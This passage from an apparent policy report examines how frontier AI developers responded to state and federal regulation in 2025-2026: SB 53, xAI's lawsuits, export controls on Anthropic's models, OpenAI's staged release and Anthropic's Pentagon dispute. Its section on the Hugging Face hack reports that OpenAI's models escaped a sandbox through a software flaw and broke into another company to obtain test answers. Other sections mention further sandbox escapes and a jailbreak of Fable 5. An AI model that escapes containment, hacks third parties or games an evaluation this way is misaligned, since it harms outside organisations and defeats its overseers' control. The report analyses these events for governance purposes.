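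Industry also tried to have federal law override the states. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. OpenAI, Meta and Google supported a moratorium of this kind, and Anthropic opposed it. California Attorney General Bonta wrote several letters to congressional leaders against the ban, according to his office. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later.

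OpenAI changed its approach in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a plan in which OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism". Congress would copy recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The plan would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main body for testing frontier models.

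Less than a year after opposing SB 53, OpenAI proposed it as part of a national standard. The law had probably proved easy to comply with, and by then a single federal version would also have protected OpenAI from stricter or conflicting rules in other states. Overriding state laws still limits regulation, but OpenAI offered federal testers a larger role in return.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI was the developer that went to court. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a separate Californian law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak against its will, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

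In April xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. It argued that the law would violate free speech by making xAI build the state's views on fairness into Grok. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the law, and its governor had expressed doubts about it when he signed it in 2024.

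xAI didn't leave either state while it was suing. During the Californian case, the state's attorney general also sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over the sexualised images that Grok was producing, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Yet in May, while still fighting a disclosure law in court, xAI agreed to testing by CAISI, which no law required.

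The lawsuits are fairly good evidence that a developer can sue a state without ending its cooperation with other officials. But neither was about frontier safety, so they don't show how xAI would respond to a mandatory safety test.

### The hack that SB 53 didn't cover

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face said that an attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

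According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

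SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

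Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED read this exception as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable because OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to escape. State officials also concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

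Legislators had narrowed the definition of an incident to reduce opposition, although it isn't clear that the earlier wording would have covered the hack. SB 1047 probably would have, because its definition included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this made critical harm more likely. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

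OpenAI told the public more than SB 53 required, which counts as cooperation. But it had less choice than it appears, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and those didn't trigger the law either.

The state still had older powers. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and later subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, claiming that OpenAI's lack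 of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

### What OpenAI then asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during pre-release training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

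This would be stricter than disclosure, because a developer would have to watch for danger and improve its security. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits this definition. The definition might not cover a model that escaped its test environment without breaking into another organisation, one that sabotaged its developer's own systems, or one that shut down a hospital's network without reading its files. A developer that monitored for incidents could also detect one and tell nobody, unless legislators widened the reporting duty as well.

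OpenAI had several possible reasons to ask. It cited the recent incidents and had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it could improve its security. It was also under investigation and had an interest in appearing responsible.

Competition may have mattered too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The technology executive Darren Kimura told Fortune that large companies could absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. OpenAI was already paying for these safeguards, so a rule requiring them of every developer would cost it little extra but raise its rivals' costs. Its request for regulation is therefore weaker evidence that it would welcome a stricter demand that it wasn't already meeting.

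The request came ten days before the legislature's last day for passing bills that year. No amendment along these lines is known to have passed, so any change would probably have to wait until 2027.

### Why opposition predicts so little

Opposing a bill costs a developer far less than leaving a market. Suppose a disclosure law would cost a developer $20 million a year, and $1 million of lobbying would make it 10 percentage points less likely to pass. The lobbying is worthwhile because it saves an expected $2 million in the first year alone. If the law passes anyway, the developer would do better to comply than to leave, since leaving would avoid the $20 million cost but give up the $1.5 billion a year in profit from the earlier invented example.

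The same developer would also lobby against a rule on training that cost it $2.4 billion, and it might leave if leaving freed it from the rule. Its letters to legislators could look much the same in both cases. A firm's opposition shows that it expects a rule to cost it something, but shows very little about whether the cost is high enough to make it leave.

This reasoning applies less well to informal cooperation, since a developer could reduce testers' access without losing customers. Developers' past behaviour is more useful evidence here. OpenAI opposed SB 53 while committing to work with CAISI, and xAI signed a testing agreement during a lawsuit. Both are evidence against the strong version of the withdrawal argument. But neither firm faced a CAISI demand it disliked, and a small loss of candour with Californian officials would be almost impossible to detect.

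The evidence also covers only the less strict kinds of regulation. SB 53 requires little beyond what the largest developers had already promised, and it allows developers to release models without prior approval. Compliance with it is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to licensing or limits on training.

California dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 in 2025 to reduce opposition, and a year later the largest developers accepted such audits under the White House accord. The legislators may have given up more than they needed to, although the accord is voluntary.

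## What developers did when the US government restricted their models in 2026

California's law lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes its safety plans and follows them. The US government went much further in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take two newly released models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at officials' request. These were the strictest demands yet made over a frontier model's capabilities. In effect, the government was exercising a power to block releases, the fourth step on the ladder of strictness, although Congress had passed no law creating that power.

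### The executive order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. White House officials then drafted an executive order, much milder than the later restrictions, under which developers could choose to let the government examine such models before release.

President Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, and had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft too, while OpenAI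 supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

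The leaked draft had contained the same disclaimer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the main difference was that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. One of the firm's directors called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the order was otherwise much the same as the draft.

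Officials cut the maximum wait from 90 days to 30 before any developer had to decide whether to accept it, which is a small example of the selection effect. The cut mattered less than a similar one in a binding law would have, because a developer that disliked the 90-day maximum could have offered less time or stayed out.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order set no penalties for developers that stayed out, but that those developers might find it harder to win government contracts. OpenAI publicly welcomed the order. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that the White House stressed how limited the order was, writing, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

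Agencies had 60 days to design the review process, so it didn't exist yet when officials became alarmed about a particular model ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable launch several times and officials hadn't objected.

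Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials about this on 11 June. The next day, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, report that Amodei defended the safeguards in three calls with the officials and argued that such a narrow jailbreak was much less dangerous than one that unlocked the whole model.

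Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials hadn't given it any details, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's side also said that the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Either way, the models were still available that afternoon.

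At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed government approval to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

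Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying but disagreed with the decision. It objected to the evidence and the procedure, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

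That day, Anthropic left Fable 5 online while officials were asking it to take the model down, then removed it within five hours of receiving a legal order. Complying with the order was at least as burdensome as granting the request would have been. The difference was that Anthropic now faced penalties for refusing.

An informal request could still be enough when the company had little to lose by complying. Some weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Complying meant losing one customer, a much smaller loss than withdrawing a flagship product three days after its launch.

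Anthropic might have been able to challenge the order in court. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written the export laws for models that people use over the internet. An affected customer, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, did sue, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). There is no report that Anthropic did. A lawsuit could have taken months, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

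Leaving the country wouldn't have helped either. Under the participation condition, leaving is worthwhile only if it frees the firm from the rule, but export controls apply to technology taken out of the country.

### What Anthropic offered in return

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

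On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its own foreign employees use it. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

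Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose them if the company broke its word, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company described its own undertakings in more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

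- It would give the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a large amount of computing power for testing.
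- It would work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

The government probably gained more from the undertakings than from the classifier. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If these results are right, blocking the technique in Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Earlier access to future models and their safeguards would be useful for much longer.

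Most of these undertakings count as cooperation because no statute requires them, though a firm that can lose its best product for breaking a promise isn't acting entirely freely. They also overlap with the work Anthropic had been doing with government testers for nearly two years. The company said that the list reflected this work as well as new proposals, so it is hard to say how much the government gained. But Anthropic did not offer less than before, contrary to what the withdrawal argument would predict after a demand this strict.

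### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

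OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of its most powerful model. On 26 June it opened a limited preview to about 20 partners, a figure that The Stack attributed to Bloomberg. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received the government's feedback on them.

OpenAI objected publicly while it complied. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It said it had agreed to the process because this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

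CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told employees to expect a wait of a couple of weeks, so OpenAI knew roughly what it was agreeing to. He later called it "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

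It's debatable whether OpenAI had a free choice. When a source said that the administration had given the "green light" for the wider launch, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official's statement was consistent with the executive order. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic face export controls after it didn't grant a similar request. After those controls, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House."

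Fear may not have been the only reason OpenAI agreed to delay its release. It began discussing the release with officials before Anthropic took its models offline, and it had supported the executive order. It may have agreed partly because it thought a short delay was reasonable, or because it wanted to help design the permanent process. We can't tell which of these motives mattered, because the request was voluntary but came just after a rival had lost its best models.

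### Whether any developer then cut its cooperation

There is no public report of a developer ending a testing agreement, withholding a model from CAISI or telling officials less because of these restrictions. Anthropic promised more access, and OpenAI supplied staff for the government's tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also gave officials comments on the draft of the voluntary framework that the June order required, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

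On 4 August the White House invited developers to discuss the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and several smaller companies also attended. Most attendees signed the accord on outside audits the following month.

Outsiders cannot easily see when a developer cuts the government's access to its models, and the administration decided not to publish the framework. However, officials criticised Anthropic by name within a day of the June dispute, so they would probably have said publicly if a large developer had stopped sharing its models altogether.

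Google, Meta and xAI also kept cooperating, but there are no reports that the government restricted any of their models in June or July. An official told Axios in June that the administration didn't regard other developers' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

Google had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May. After the export controls, it joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Jailbreaks of Google's own models would presumably be rated on the same scale, so it had a commercial reason to take part as well as a reason to help the government.

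Meta's and xAI's behaviour is more informative, because their leaders had reportedly tried to stop the milder plan. Zuckerberg opposed the May draft, but Meta attended the August meeting and signed the September accord. Musk also opposed the draft, weeks after xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models. There is no report that xAI ended that agreement, and its parent company, SpaceX, signed the accord. xAI isn't among the reported August attendees, but the reported lists were incomplete.

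The export controls may have made companies less willing to tell the government about flaws they find in other developers' models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its warning led the government to shut down Anthropic's best product. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Another firm in Amazon's position might now tell only the developer. Nobody has reported such a case, and Amazon later worked with Anthropic on the jailbreak scale. But governments learn about dangerous models from customers and investors as well as developers, and a sudden shutdown could make all of them more careful about what they report.

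### Complaints about improvised control

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, executives at frontier developers were telling Politico that the Trump administration's improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Many in the industry had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, and some of them now wanted formal rules.

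The comparison with Biden doesn't show whether developers objected to improvisation or to strictness. His executive order, which Trump cancelled, required developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. Executives would very likely prefer that to losing a product with a few hours' notice, even under carefully written rules.

The complaints suggest that unpredictability was a large part of the problem. When officials called Anthropic, nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act. A source told Axios that a common standard might have prevented the export controls. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said that the United States had acquired an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". A developer that knew the test in advance could run it before launch and fix any problems it found, which Anthropic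 had no way of doing in June.

The developers also objected to different things in their public statements. OpenAI complained about officials controlling who could use a new model. Anthropic wanted the government to have the legal power to block unsafe releases, and asked for rules that applied equally to every developer. Under such rules, Anthropic's customers couldn't have switched to an equally capable model from a rival that was still allowed to sell it. Both developers later called for binding limits of other kinds.

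In May the industry had a chance to get a more predictable process, but Trump cancelled the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein then warned that without such a process the White House would improvise "in short order" when a serious threat arrived, and would probably overreach. The White House imposed the export controls 17 days later. Signing on 21 May might not have prevented this, since the agencies would still have needed time to design the framework. But lobbying against the mild process proposed in May did not protect developers from government restrictions, which were stricter and imposed less formally.

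### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic had already refused a US government demand once that year. Its contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

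Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days. Defence contractors couldn't use it on Pentagon work either. The designation threatened a $200 million contract and relied on a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

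Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. On 27 August, a judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

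This is the clearest case of a frontier developer refusing its own government despite serious consequences, and it supports the premise that developers can withhold cooperation and stay in business. Anthropic lost federal business and spent months in court, yet investors valued it at $965 billion in a funding round that closed in May, more than two months after the designation. It could manage without the Pentagon as a customer. Being unable to sell its best models to anyone was a much greater threat, and Herrera and Nolan called the threat from the June export controls "existential".

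The dispute is poor evidence that developers would refuse stricter safety demands, because the Pentagon wanted weaker safeguards. But it shows that a developer's leaders can accept losses for a principle, and another developer's leaders might care as much about the freedom to release models.

Anthropic also kept cooperating on other matters. When it introduced Mythos in April, a month after the designation, it consulted US security agencies about which additional companies should get access to it. The California judge noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic.

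### A home government with legal force

| Demand in 2026 | Legal force | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Drop two limits on military use | Contract term | Anthropic refused, lost federal business and sued |
| Cut off one company from Mythos | Request | Anthropic agreed quickly |
| Take Fable 5 down | Request, then a deadline | Anthropic argued and left the model online |
| Keep both models from foreign nationals | Order with criminal and civil penalties | Anthropic took them offline for everyone and negotiated |
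| Limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | Request, soon after the order to Anthropic | OpenAI agreed but objected to making it permanent |

Anthropic refused or resisted the two burdensome demands it could legally turn down, and obeyed the one it couldn't. This counts against the strong version of the withdrawal argument, since the most forceful demand led to more cooperation. But it also suggests that a government that relies on voluntary cooperation may not get much when its requests are burdensome. OpenAI's consent is an exception to this only if the order to Anthropic didn't influence OpenAI.

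Few other governments could have done the same. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that need American data centres, contracts and investors, and US export law could affect their sales worldwide. If Britain had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic could have complied by withdrawing it only from British users. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to rely less on American AI.

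The restrictions were also short. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, and Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout. OpenAI waited 13 days for its full launch. A developer might tolerate delays like these once but fight a law that imposed them on every new model, particularly if foreign rivals could release theirs immediately.

Both companies expected the restrictions to end soon, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic described the order as a misunderstanding on the first night. Within a week, one of its executives had told reporters the company was "very confident" of restoring the models in the coming days, and US officials had said they would lift the controls once Anthropic addressed their concerns. Anthropic's plans to go public made a quick settlement even more valuable. A firm facing a permanent restriction would gain less from pleasing officials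 and more from going to court.

National security probably made refusal harder too. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the order to suspicions that a Chinese organisation had used Mythos. An American company that defied such an order would have risked looking indifferent to Chinese espionage. Officials who wanted to delay a model over a safety concern, such as the possibility that it might deceive its developers, would have a less familiar argument and perhaps less public support.

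Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, although Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune (2026). If the observers were right, Anthropic made its undertakings partly to make peace with a hostile administration, and a developer on better terms with officials might have offered less. OpenAI, which was on better terms with them, accepted the delay to GPT-5.6 and helped with the tests, but there is no report that it promised anything like Anthropic's list in return.

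## Changes in cooperation that strictness does not explain

If strict demands make developers less cooperative, loosening those demands should not reduce cooperation. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump cancelled the order that had required developers to share safety test results. Yet over the next 14 months, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their safety commitments, and some safety reports came late or not at all. In the second half of 2026, legislators demanded much more than before, and the leaders of both companies called for binding limits on their own work. Competition, politics and safety incidents are the main rival explanations for both changes.

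### Promises that weakened without a new demand

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, but it would allow the company to do less for safety because of a rival's behaviour, whatever governments were asking for.

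Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its responsible scaling policy dropped the original's commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest protections are now in the second group. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also took on new duties, including regular public reports on its models' risks.

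Anthropic gave several reasons for giving up the promise. Rivals were pressing ahead, so stopping alone might leave less careful developers in front. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It had promised some security for future models that probably no company could achieve without government help. It also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. This last reason is nearly the opposite of the withdrawal argument, since Anthropic was giving up a promise partly because governments had demanded too little of everyone.

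Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth demanded that it drop its limits on military use. Some people suspected a connection because of the timing, but those limits were in Anthropic's contracts and usage rules, not its scaling policy, and Anthropic refused the demand two days later.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy don't count as withdrawal, because no government demand prompted them. Developers' commitments can evidently shrink a good deal without a strict new rule, so if a developer weakened its framework after a strict law passed, that alone wouldn't show that the law was the cause.

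Late safety reports are a similar case. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a safety report, which critics found thin. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Time magazine reported that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its public release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without any safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days.

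Competition is a plausible cause, because a developer rushing to release a model has less time to test it and write up the results. The EU was drafting its Code of Practice that spring, but the Code's duties hadn't begun, neither company blamed them, and both later signed the Code.

### Scores for kept promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on how well their public behaviour matched the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

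Strictness may explain part of the low security score, since good security is expensive. However, the study relied on what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent security that kept the details secret would also have scored badly. Strictness can't explain the wide gap between OpenAI and the average, because the commitments were the same for everyone.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index for December 2025 shows a similar spread. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on preparing for AI that people might be unable to control. Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment less than three months after receiving one of the two highest grades, so the grades were not a reliable guide to which promises companies would keep.

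### Leaders who asked for limits

The change in the other direction began in July 2026. By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies went beyond regulation of individual models and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

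On 12 September Amodei himself called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and said the second needed the whole industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

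A second round came on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what each leader asked for, and the requests differed greatly.

Amodei's proposal was the most specific. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside each company, and suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one. These measures would reach the top two steps on the ladder of strictness.

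Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They wanted to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without those details, nobody can estimate how much the proposal would burden OpenAI.

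Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Both statements are compatible with almost any law, including a mild one, so they are poor evidence that Google or Microsoft would accept the limits Amodei described.

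Some developers also made sacrifices. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

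OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated environment for running models), and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". No law required either company to stop. Google DeepMind gave a more mixed signal. The day before Hassabis's statement, it credited a leap in Gemini's performance to self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

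### Incidents, politics and self-interest

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been speeding up progress since about the summer, and he feared that this progress could outpace developers' ability to control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

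The incident explains what happened in September well, but not the July plans. The three leaders had published those plans by 17 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had reported the break-in on the 16th. Politics explains the July plans better, since they came soon after the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, when executives had started asking for formal rules to replace improvised ones.

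Pressure from staff probably mattered as well. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed the companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A developer depends on a few thousand employees whom rivals would gladly hire, so its leaders may find them harder to ignore than legislators.

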